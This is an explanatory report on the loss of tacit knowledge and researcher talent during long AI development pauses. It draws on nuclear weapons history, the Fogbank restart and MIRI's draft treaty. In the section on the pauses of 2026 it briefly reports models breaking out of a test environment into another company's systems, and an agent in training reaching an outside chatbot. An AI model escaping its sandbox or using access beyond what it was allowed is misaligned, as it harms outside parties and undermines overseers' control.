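# Loss of researcher talent and tacit knowledge during long pauses in AI development

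## What a pause would stop, and what knowledge it would put at risk

A pause in AI development is a period in which companies or governments stop training more capable AI models, and sometimes also stop the research that leads to them. Proposals run from a few weeks to several decades. Arguments about a pause usually concern safety and competition between countries, but during a long pause researchers would also take other work, teams would break up, and unwritten know-how could disappear. Nobody knows how much would be lost, how fast, or how long a restart would then take, because AI development has never stopped for several years. The evidence is indirect and comes from nuclear weapons laboratories, dormant production programmes, factories, scientists who lost their posts, and earlier slumps in AI research.

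Suppose a laboratory stops for five years and loses its whole staff, but keeps its papers, code and model weights (the billions of numbers that make up a trained model). On the first day back, new staff could load the weights if suitable chips were still running, use the old model much as its makers did, and ask it to explain the code. They could also read the papers and repeat old experiments on a small scale. But they probably could not start work on a better model with any confidence, or even retrain the old one from scratch, because the code would contain the settings the last team chose but few of the reasons for them, and very little about the settings that failed. The restart time is how long developers take after a pause to regain the capability they had when it began. In this example, it depends on how much the new staff would have to learn to make a model like the one they already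 have.

### Tacit and explicit knowledge

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the mid-twentieth century and summed it up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. For example, people recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how, and nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a description.

In a 1995 study of nuclear weapons design, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi defined the idea more practically. Carrigan (2007) quotes their wording in *Learning to build the bomb*. Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", which people can store, copy and pass on without meeting. Tacit knowledge "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly", so people learn it mainly by working with someone who has it. MacKenzie and Spinardi used the distinction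 to argue that the world could partly uninvent nuclear weapons if the designers' tacit knowledge died out.

Their definition covers both knowledge that can't be put into words and knowledge that nobody has bothered to put into words. Carrigan's main example is of the second kind. Iranian engineers had the materials and plenty of information for building uranium centrifuges, yet many of their machines went out of balance and destroyed themselves. The engineers eventually found that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands. At 60,000 to 80,000 revolutions a minute, a drop of sweat is enough to wreck a rotor. The need to wear gloves would have been easy to write down, and the Iranians discovered it without outside help, after losing a number of centrifuges and, in Carrigan's estimate, probably some weeks of work.

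People can rediscover lost tacit knowledge by trial and error. How hard this is depends on how many trials they need and how much time and computing power each one takes. A small machine learning experiment that fails may waste an afternoon, while a failed training run at the largest scale can occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

### Where the know-how sits

An ordinary problem in AI development shows how scattered this knowledge is. To train a language model, engineers feed it text in batches, and a program adjusts the model's weights after each batch. The engineers watch the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and expect it to fall. Suppose the loss jumps three weeks into a large run. The jump may be harmless and pass within minutes, or it may come from a batch of garbled data, adjustments that are too large, rounding errors in low-precision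 arithmetic, or a faulty chip that returns wrong numbers without reporting an error. The engineer on duty can wait, go back to a saved copy of the model and skip the data that came next, make the adjustments smaller, or look for the faulty machine. None of these remedies is secret, but engineers learn which one fits a given loss curve largely by watching other runs go wrong.

Individual researchers hold part of that skill. They can lose it by leaving the field, or more gradually by staying in it without practising. If a pause lasted several decades, most of the remaining skill would be lost as researchers retired.

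Another part of this tacit knowledge is shared across the team. One colleague knows the data, another knows the network that links the chips, and everyone has learned whose warnings to take seriously. A team that disperses loses this knowledge even if its members keep their individual skills, and a company that later hired the same people into new groups would recover only some of it.

A third part of the knowledge is in records, such as logs of earlier runs, internal documents, chat messages, and results of failed experiments. Copies protect these records from destruction, provided that somebody pays for the storage and no owner deletes them when a company closes, but they do not preserve the context needed to understand them. For example, the log entry "same problem as in March" is of no use to a reader who does not know what went wrong in March.

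The rest of the knowledge is in equipment and software. Engineers build much of their judgement into tools, such as a program that detects a jump in training loss and restarts the run from a saved copy. These tools preserve know-how well while the machines around them keep working. But chips wear out, suppliers stop supporting old hardware, and software depends on other software that keeps changing. After five years, some archived code may need repairs before it will run on any machine on sale.

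The laboratory in the five-year example has protected its records and, if somebody maintains the machines, its tools. It has done nothing to preserve the knowledge held by its people and teams, which includes most of its tacit knowledge.

### Training halts and research bans

How much knowledge a pause puts at risk depends heavily on what it forbids. A training halt forbids training AI models above a set scale but leaves research and the use of existing models legal. A research ban also forbids work on better AI algorithms and methods.

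Who keeps a job depends on whether the pause is a training halt or a research ban. Under a training halt, companies could still sell access to their existing models, so the engineers who run those models would stay. Researchers could still test new methods on small models and publish the results, so written knowledge about AI would keep growing. The people who manage the largest training runs would lose their practice, though they might keep their salaries. Under a research ban, people who work on algorithms would have to stop and find permitted work, at the same company or elsewhere.

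A training halt is therefore much the milder of the two for skills, but it is hard to sustain for long. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, explain why by estimating algorithmic efficiency, which is how much AI capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. On the historical trend they use, the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a halt caps training at a fixed number of operations and research continues, the best legal model therefore improves every year. After five years the factor is 3^5, or 243, so a run at a cap of 10^24 operations would match what took about 2.4 × 10^26 operations at the start.

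Sudden advances would weaken the cap faster. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress in one step. Progress might well slow during a halt, since researchers could no longer test their ideas at the largest scale, but it would have to slow greatly for a fixed cap to remain effective for ten years.

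Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt has to restrict research as well as training. If they are right, anyone who wants a long pause has a reason to restrict research too, which would put people out of work, so longer pauses would tend to be the ones that lose skill. People disagree about whether that loss would be a harm of the pause or one of its aims. They also disagree about the size of the overhang, the unused potential, such as better chips, that could make progress jump when the pause ends.

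### The most detailed proposal for a long halt

Scher and his co-authors work in the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers expect superhuman AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. Under their draft treaty of November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft adds a lower ceiling of 10^23 operations for post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw model into a useful assistant. Owners would have to move any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or equivalent hardware, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

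People could go on using existing models, and the chips that run them would stay in service. That would preserve much of the know-how built into the equipment, along with the jobs of the people who maintain it. Some training skill would survive too, because engineers could still do medium-scale training runs with old methods. The largest legal run would be about a quarter the size of DeepSeek-R1's, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations. But engineers could not practise developing new methods, because inspectors would check that runs used only approved ones, for instance from a fixed list, and would treat a new algorithm as evidence of a violation.

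Article VIII of the draft, on research, goes further and covers methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as the design of better AI chips and advances in making them. An international body would sort this work into controlled research, which could continue under supervision, and banned research. States would have to prevent anyone from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing banned research. This may be the most important clause in the document for tacit knowledge. If that knowledge passes mainly from person to person, a ban on supervising and teaching would block the main way it spreads, and even an expert who remembered everything could not lawfully train a successor.

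The draft permits and encourages AI for particular purposes, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. Researchers who moved into these fields would keep using many of their general skills. Scher and colleagues accept that other experts may end up unemployed, and point to the International Science and Technology Center, which governments set up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. The coalition could also interview former AI researchers and monitor where they work in order to catch violations. If the halt ended, a government could use the same records to find people to call back.

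Scher and colleagues want the halt to last as long as the danger does, "potentially decades". They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. One possible condition they name for lifting the halt is a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend) with a record of success over years. The length of the halt matters greatly for skills, because after five years most of the original experts would still be of working age and employers could in principle rehire them, whereas after thirty a restart would depend almost entirely on what those experts had passed on.

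### How many people hold the knowledge

Scher and colleagues write that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to restrict. They base this on several counts of progressively broader groups of people, which they give in their commentary on Article IX, the article on verification.

| Group | Estimate by Scher and colleagues | Basis |
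|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | Common belief in the field, and an interview with the head of an Amazon AI laboratory |
| Technical staff of top AI companies | About 5,000 | 2,708 names on the contributor lists of six models, rounded up |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | An estimate of attendance |
| Employees of relevant hardware companies | About a million | Staff numbers of ten companies, which add up to 896,000 |
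| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions or tens of millions | Users of a model-sharing site, students of a popular online course |

"Thousands or tens of thousands" thus runs roughly from company staff to conference attendees, and these are only orders of magnitude. The contributor lists range from 168 names for the Chinese model Kimi K2 to 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, but the spread probably reflects how each company gives credit as much as how many people were needed. The team rounded up so far because Anthropic and xAI publish too little detail to count their contributors. The estimate for the smallest group has the weakest support. David Luan, who ran the Amazon laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a very large computing budget. That is one manager's view, and we can infer little from it about how long somebody else would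 need to learn the job.

The team made these counts to show that inspectors could keep track of the people who matter. If only a few hundred people have the critical skills, those skills could be lost if those people changed careers. The small number would also make it cheap to pay a retained core, if the treaty allowed one. A retained core is a small group of experts kept at work during a halt so that a full team can form around them again.

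### The pauses of 2026

No government has adopted anything like MIRI's draft, but some AI companies and their employees have taken up the idea of slowing down. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signers, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the opposing view in September, saying "We can't pause" because China would not, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI has voluntarily paused some of its work twice. In August it announced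 a two-week stop to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release, after some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). After an agent in training found a way to reach an outside chatbot, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), which covers OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

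These episodes reveal little about lost skill. Two weeks is too short for teams to scatter or for hardware and software to go out of date. Much of the work also continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs, other research and product work went ahead during the August pause. Security engineering delayed the return to full speed. On 18 August, after the two weeks had ended, OpenAI still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and many jobs involving its new model Astra were waiting to move to better-protected systems. That kind of delay reflects how long it takes to rebuild a computing environment with the staff still in place.

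After a short pause like the one in September, a company can expect to restart with the same staff. The Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided not to resume the training run in which the incident had happened and to start a new one with stronger safeguards. That is a reasonable choice for a company that still employs the people who set up the first run.

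## The argument that nuclear weapons could be uninvented

A study of lasers strongly influenced the idea that a society could keep the documents for a technology and still lose the ability to make it. In the early 1970s, the British sociologist Harry Collins studied how the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser, spread from the Quebec laboratory that first built one to others that wanted their own. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, found that almost all the groups that got one to work had been in personal contact with a group that already had one.

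Collins recalled in Physics Today's *Q&A* that groups using only published articles built something that looked like a laser but did not work. One cause was that a wire was too long. The circuit diagram showed a large capacitor (a device that stores electric charge) connected to an electrode, but circuit diagrams do not show distances. Anyone working from the diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, too far below the electrode. People who had visited a laboratory with a working laser knew to build a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

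Sociologists cannot observe tacit knowledge directly, so they use failed copies like these as evidence of it. Suppose two competent groups have the same written instructions, but only one has spent time with people who have already done the job. If only that group succeeds, it probably learned something from those people that the instructions left out.

In real cases, a well-connected group may also have more money or better technicians, and a group that fails may have given up too early. Pinch (2013), another sociologist of science, questioned some of Collins's examples and the conclusions he drew from them. A failed copy also doesn't show whether the missing knowledge could have been written down. The length of the wire, like the gloves in Carrigan's centrifuge example, would have been easy to record.

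In a later study, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) examined a measurement of the quality of sapphire crystals that Russian scientists had made some twenty years earlier and that others repeated only after years of effort. He again stressed personal contact, but also suggested that a small addition to published reports would make experiments easier to repeat. A laboratory that knew a long halt was coming could likewise write down more than it usually does, though its staff would still leave out whatever they did not realise a stranger would need to know.

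### The argument in steps

Writers on disarmament commonly assume that nobody can uninvent nuclear weapons, because the physics is in every university library. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, disagreed. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Designing and building nuclear weapons takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
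2. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person, mainly through shared work, and documents cannot fully store it.
3. Skills decay if people do not practise them, and die out if the people who have them train no successors.
4. Re-creating a skill that has died out is not necessarily easier than creating it was the first time, because no complete set of instructions exists to follow.
5. Therefore, if states stopped designing and producing nuclear weapons for long enough, anyone who wanted them again would have to reinvent them in part, even with the old documents in hand.

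The conclusion is more modest than the word "uninvention" suggests. MacKenzie and Spinardi write only that the tacit knowledge "might indeed vanish" after "long enough", by which they mean "say, two generations". They expect renewed development to have some of the characteristics of reinvention rather than simple copying, but they do not claim that the weapons would become impossible to make. They also think that much of the knowledge could disappear if states kept their weapons but stopped testing them.

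Premises 2 and 3 follow more or less from what tacit knowledge is. The argument therefore depends mostly on whether weapons work needs much tacit knowledge and on how hard that knowledge is to recover.

### How the weapons spread from country to country

The article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), begins its historical evidence with the first bomb project. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems of design. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 38 scientists and assistants, but less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physicists understood the physics fairly well from the start, and most of the unexpected work was engineering.

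The dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi collected for the first five countries to develop nuclear weapons show that the later ones took longer. If written knowledge were enough, the later countries should have been much faster, since they knew that a bomb was possible and some had detailed descriptions of one.

| Country | Start of programme | First test | Years taken | Close contact with an earlier design team | Tried to copy an earlier design |
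|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | About 9 | No | No evidence of it |

The Soviet bomb project is the closest case to a test of whether a bomb can be built from documents alone. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a detailed diagram and description of the first American bomb. Soviet designers decided that copying it would be safer than relying on their own design, and Stalin gave their work top priority. Yuli Khariton, who led them, asked for 70 people but eventually needed many times that number. He later said that Fuchs's information had not reduced the experimental work much, because his staff had to repeat all the calculations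 and experiments.

Britain took five years to build a bomb, even though more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and members of that group had written a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the laboratory's work. The bomb also differed from the American one. Planners in 1944 had expected to need fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together, but by 1952 more than 1,000 people worked on weapons alone. One reason for the difficulty was that each of the British scientists had seen only some of the work at Los Alamos. They could list the bomb's components but often did not know how to make them. A retained core of twenty excellent people may likewise be too small to preserve a field if they come from too few specialties.

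Later cases fit the same pattern, though the evidence is weaker. US officials said that China gave Pakistan a successfully tested design, and that Pakistani engineers still needed several years to master it. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted from Western companies and searched the published literature thoroughly, but it had no bomb after more than fifteen years, partly because it was short of skilled staff.

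This record supports premise 1, but less firmly than the table suggests. Each country had to produce its own nuclear material as well as design a weapon, and producing the material was usually the larger job. The countries also differed in wealth and urgency. For these reasons MacKenzie and Spinardi rule out any conclusion of the form "it takes x months or years to design a nuclear weapon".

Some of the historical evidence counts against MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument. Other countries' first tests all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if the work depends heavily on local skills that newcomers lack. The first three tests by Livermore, the second US weapons laboratory, did fail or disappoint, even though it had full access to Los Alamos's records when it opened in 1952. Livermore had few experienced designers, but it was also deliberately trying new designs, so its failures are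 weak evidence of how well people can copy old ones. Three of the four countries that followed the United States from atomic to hydrogen bombs made that step faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that tacit knowledge may matter less for this step than for developing an atomic bomb.

This evidence also does not fully support the conclusion, because all of these countries were learning to make a bomb for the first time, and most were building a nuclear industry at the same time. A country restarting a once-successful programme after a long halt might still have some of the buildings, suppliers and retired staff, so it could take much less time than the countries in the table.

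### What the designers said about judgment

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, mostly at Los Alamos and Livermore. By then designers relied on computer programs of 100,000 to a million lines to predict how a weapon would behave. The designers said that these programs had not made the tacit knowledge explicit. The programs left out some of the physics and approximated the rest, and a prediction counted as pretty good if the measured energy of the explosion came within 25 percent of it. Designers learned which results to trust by comparing many predictions with many tests.

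New designers therefore took a long time to train. One interviewee thought a newcomer with a background in the relevant physics needed five years to become useful, and another put full training at ten. One designer tried to write a classified textbook of everything he knew and found he could not. Designers also relied on each other's judgment. Young designers took their results to senior colleagues for review, and no design went into production without extensive criticism from others. By one estimate, the United States had about eighty good designers at the peak around 1976 and only about fifty in the late 1980s. Mackenzie and Spinardi wrote in a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that the number was shrinking fast as key staff retired or left.

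The designers had a motive to exaggerate the importance of their own judgment. If only experienced people could vouch for a weapon, and only tests could give them experience, then testing had to continue, which would protect the designers' jobs. But the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a test ban also accepted that tacit knowledge mattered. So did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have gained from claiming that their programs were enough. Most of the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons with little margin for error, so their experience may not apply to simple ones.

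The interviews also describe a real pause. The United States voluntarily stopped testing for about three years from 1958, while its laboratories stayed open. Designers relied more and more on their programs, and some senior staff left towards the end. "Young folks really believe them if the old timers have left", one interviewee said of the calculations. After testing resumed, a test showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how their weapons changed with age, which cast doubt on many of the weapons in the stockpile. In this account, the pause did less damage to the staff's skills than to their judgment of how far to trust their own predictions. The evidence is only what a few people remembered some thirty years later, but the pause was about as long as those in many AI proposals.

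MacKenzie and Spinardi name three things that would make reinvention easier than premise 4 alone implies. People would know that nuclear weapons could be built, which by itself would focus their efforts. They could draw on tacit knowledge from related work, such as civilian nuclear power. And they might find a simpler route to a crude weapon than the elaborate programmes of the past. Even so, MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, because having to regain it would slow a return to nuclear weapons and might give other states time to detect the attempt. The loss of skill is therefore useful to supporters of disarmament.

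### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore had already tested part of this argument in secret. In 1964 its managers wanted to know whether a small country could design a bomb without classified information. They asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to produce a credible design from public sources. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965. None of the three had worked on nuclear weapons.

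According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the physicists could use the laboratory's computers but had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because its members feared that a raised eyebrow or a surprised expression would give something away. This rule made the experiment a good test of design without personal contact, since it cut off the informal guidance that Collins's laser builders had relied on.

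The team finished its design after about three person-years of work, spread over nearly three calendar years. Nobody built the bomb, but after the last of many briefings to government officials, a Livermore weapons designer told Dobson and Selden that it would have had an effect of the same order as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that the limiting factor was access to nuclear material, not scientific know-how.

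That conclusion is partly right. The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that only somebody trained by an earlier designer can design a basic nuclear weapon. Three able physicists with a library and a computer were enough, according to the experts who judged the result. It also supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's point about feasibility, because the physicists said that knowing a bomb could work was one of their main advantages over the wartime scientists. But James Frank, the Livermore designer who edited the report, put the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded.

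A design on paper is less informative about building a bomb. Los Alamos had the basic idea by early 1943, and most of the later effort went into making parts that behaved as the drawings required. The three physicists did not have to do that work. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it in writing, and anonymous weapons designers calculated the result and sent it back. A badly made part could therefore never spoil an experiment, and the team received answers that a real newcomer would have had to find by trial and error. The report also assumed that the country already had factories, workshops and test facilities, along with several hundred people to produce the nuclear material. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, lists money and institutions able to manage large construction projects among the things a state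 needs, and a library cannot supply either.

So the experiment narrows premise 1. For a basic weapon, the hard-to-replace tacit knowledge seems to lie more in manufacturing, and in organising the people who do it, than in design. The judgment of experienced designers may matter most for refined weapons and for deciding whether an untested weapon will work.

### What happened to the designers after 1992

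The United States conducted its last nuclear test in September 1992, and the laboratories have since had to vouch for the weapons without testing them. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (McNamara, 2006) reports that Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers between 1993 and 1996, while more than 400 left. Laura McNamara, an anthropologist who spent six years at the laboratory from 1997, met engineers who called themselves dinosaurs, and one who asked her how to save a dying culture.

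The outlook then changed when the government funded a programme called Stockpile Stewardship, which replaced tests with supercomputers, large lasers and smaller experiments. Its budget began at $4.5 billion a year and later passed $8 billion, as the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson recounts in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. The designers' situation was therefore very different from the one in premise 3. They had lost their most important kind of experiment, but they still had jobs, colleagues, successors and a reason to keep working.

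The laboratories tried to save the old knowledge by scanning documents, filming veterans talking about past projects, and building archives. McNamara doubts that the archives were worth much by themselves, because a memo written during preparations for a test made sense to the people who were preparing that test. She watched one retired scientist add notes to data from the 1980s, and he told her, "This is all in my head." He was adding the notes because many things could distort the readings, and a person without test experience might not know to allow for them.

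Teaching seems to have worked better. In the late 1990s, senior designers at Los Alamos set up TITANS, a two-year classified course for newcomers, with a thesis and an oral examination in front of experienced designers. The lecturers mixed technical lessons with stories of failed tests and lucky discoveries. One young designer told McNamara that he was "learning the lore" from two respected senior designers he worked with. Gusterson saw a similar change at Livermore, where new forms of apprenticeship and new ways of settling whose judgment counted replaced the ones that tests had provided.

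Even a perfect course for designers would have covered only part of the skill. McNamara writes that no single person ever understood everything about conducting a nuclear test, because a test drew on designers, engineers, machinists, drillers, radiochemists and many others. She thinks capturing old knowledge mattered far less than getting people from different disciplines to work together on new problems. That work probably creates tacit knowledge too, since a researcher who spends ten years checking computer models against small experiments is likely to acquire unwritten skills, though not the same ones as someone who has run tests.

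McNamara concluded that MacKenzie and Spinardi had underestimated the laboratories. Nearly fifteen years after the last test, the laboratories were recruiting and training people and hoped to certify a new warhead without testing it. She attributed this mainly to the country's continued reliance on nuclear deterrence, which gave newcomers a reason to learn. Ritchie (2023) makes a compatible argument about disarmament in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*. He argues that making disarmament hard to reverse means unravelling a whole system of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, and that the erosion of tacit knowledge is one part of this.

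Nobody can check this good news directly. One senior designer complained to McNamara that tests had once shown who the real experts were, and asked who would certify their replacements. Another told Gusterson in 1995 that an inexperienced designer with a computer program is like a drunk driver, wrongly sure of his own judgment. Gusterson points out that Livermore moved within about a decade from insisting that tests were essential to insisting that they were not. Each position protected a budget, first for testing and then for stewardship, so neither is very good evidence of how much skill survived.

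The National Ignition Facility, the giant laser that Livermore built for the stewardship programme, provides a partial check. In 2012 the Department of Energy complained that the laser's experiments were producing less energy than the computer programs predicted. In December 2022, ten years after its former director had expected, the laser achieved ignition, meaning that a fusion experiment released more energy than the laser delivered to it. The staff's predictions were overconfident, but the staff could correct them with real experiments and eventually reached the goal.

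Skills that people stopped using altogether survived less well. The specialists who had designed instruments for underground tests were ageing. The average age in their division was 49 in 2000, and one of their groups lost most of its members to retirement within about four years. American factories also lost manufacturing skills and later had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a material used in some warheads.

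### How far the argument applies to AI

The comparison is weakest for manufacturing, because copies of a model's weights are identical, while warheads made from the same drawings can differ. Suppliers and materials change, and workers fill gaps in the instructions in their own ways, so designers have to judge whether the differences matter. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that copying a computer program is much easier than writing it. A restarted AI laboratory could therefore compare each new attempt with the old model, whereas the Soviet designers had only a description of the bomb they were trying to copy. Making chips, however, is a physical craft that probably depends on tacit knowledge at least as much as weapons production does.

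AI experiments are also much cheaper to repeat than nuclear tests. A complicated nuclear test could take hundreds of people several years to prepare and cost tens of millions of dollars, and the explosion destroyed the device and any instruments close to it. An AI researcher can train a small model thousands of times, changing one setting each time and recording the results in detail. Where results from small models also hold for large ones, new staff could probably recover lost know-how by trial and error in months. Attempts to replicate AI papers provide more direct evidence than the history of weapons about how much know-how new staff would have to recover.

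The largest training runs are more like nuclear tests. They are rare and expensive, few people have led one, and some faults appear only at full scale. After a ten-year halt, a team might have many people who understood small models thoroughly but nobody who had managed a frontier run. The American testing moratorium of 1958 suggests that such a team could go wrong by trusting extrapolations because no senior colleague was left to question them. The team would at least discover its mistake sooner than a weapons designer would, because the loss curve often shows that a large run is going badly within hours or days. The failure would waste computing time and cause some delay.

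The best nuclear comparison depends on the kind of pause. A training halt would leave AI companies roughly where the weapons laboratories were after 1992, with staff, income and small experiments but no full-scale practice. The laboratories' experience suggests that a field can keep much of its skill for at least fifteen years if funding continues and new people still want to join. A research ban that scattered the staff would be closer to the case MacKenzie and Spinardi describe. But their argument concerns a gap of two generations, so it gives little reason to expect AI to be uninvented after five years.

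The teaching ban in MIRI's draft treaty would matter more over several decades. The American laboratories preserved their weapons design skills partly by having veterans lecture newcomers for two years and then test them. The draft would outlaw such a course for any AI research it bans.

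## What happened when dormant programmes were restarted

The American weapons laboratories kept their designers at work after 1992, but some of the factories that supplied them stopped production. When the government wanted the factories' products again ten or twenty years later, it had to start making them with few of the original staff. Britain had a similar experience with submarine design, and the United Nations forced Iraq to stop its nuclear programme for twelve years.

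These cases are hard to interpret because a programme that stops for a decade usually loses more than skill. Its buildings close, its suppliers switch to other work, and safety rules become stricter, so a restart can take years even if everybody remembers what to do. A pause in AI would not necessarily cause all of these problems. Under MIRI's draft treaty, for instance, many of the chips would keep running. The most relevant evidence from each case is therefore how much of the delay came from lost skill.

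### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material used in some American nuclear warheads. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it until about 1990 and then dismantled the production building. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Department of Energy agency that runs weapons production, began a programme to refurbish a submarine-launched warhead called the W76 and needed more Fogbank.

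The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later examined the restart and reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. A small pilot plant that could make test batches was the only part of the old facilities still standing.

NNSA knew all this at the start and had a sensible plan. It would open a new plant by March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process before full production. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot plant and consider a substitute material.

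The new plant opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in thirty years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train staff and calibrate instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety rules applied, and late in the project NNSA imposed stricter ones. Work in the pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, then lost its funding to other warhead programmes. After it resumed in 2004, staff learned that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality, but they did less pilot work than NNSA had planned.

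NNSA dropped the substitute almost immediately, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record in nuclear tests and partly because NNSA was confident that it could make Fogbank again. An earlier warhead refurbishment had run about two years late and more than $300 million over budget, and in its review of that project NNSA had warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again".

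In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made the material a priority across the laboratories and plants. Staff still could not solve the problems in time, and NNSA completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late.

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, but only $22 million of that went on fixing Fogbank production. Another $23 million paid for renewed work on a substitute, and $24 million kept the Pantex assembly plant in Texas on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice. (Some accounts count the $23 million twice and arrive at $92 million.)

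### The impurity that nobody knew about

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That’s So Secret* describes an account of the problem that Los Alamos published in 2009. The new team had reconstructed the process from historical records, and its product was purer than the original. But the modern purification method removed too much of an impurity that the material needed to work as intended, and that the old method had happened to leave behind. The original makers had never recorded the impurity as a requirement because they did not know it mattered. Once the new team understood this, it worked out how much of the impurity the process needed and added it.

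Nobody had ever known about the impurity, so this was not tacit knowledge in the usual sense. Retired staff could not have explained it in an interview, and neither could a core team kept on through the pause, although such a team would have gone on making good material if it had kept the old equipment running. The new team came to understand Fogbank better than the people who invented the process.

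Something similar could happen in AI. Suppose an old program for cleaning training data contains a bug that happens to improve the model. New staff who run the program unchanged keep the benefit. If they have to rewrite it because it no longer works on current machines, they may fix the bug and get a worse model, and nobody from the old team could tell them why.

Poor records can cause a related problem. In 2014 the Energy Department's Inspector General reported that weapons sites could not always find the drawings showing how they had actually built their weapons (Federation of American Scientists, *Classified Nuclear Weapon Drawings Missing at Labs*, 2014). Los Alamos officials could not explain undocumented changes to one drawing and told inspectors they had assumed the changes were needed.

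### Lost skill or bad management?

Some press coverage treated Fogbank as evidence that expertise was disappearing as Cold War staff retired. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA gets away with producing shoddy work…and even lying to the public* (2009) instead attributed the programme's problems to poor planning and incompetent management. The auditors' evidence largely supports the second explanation. They noted that the new plant and the first warhead were each a year late, and thought that NNSA might have avoided the delay by following its own plan.

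NNSA denied that it had forgotten anything. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the ordinary difficulties of starting to make a complex material, but conceded that retirements had made the job harder. Both sides had something to gain from their version, since NNSA was defending its competence and supporters of a new warhead design had used the trouble with Fogbank to argue for replacing the old warheads, as Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* points out. That group opposes new warheads and concluded that NNSA had only needed to give Fogbank some emphasis.

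The two explanations are compatible. The plant opened in about March 2006, and NNSA said it had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008. Relearning therefore took roughly two years, as NNSA had originally estimated. Those two years were necessary because knowledge had been lost, and they started a year late because of bad management.

### Plutonium pits

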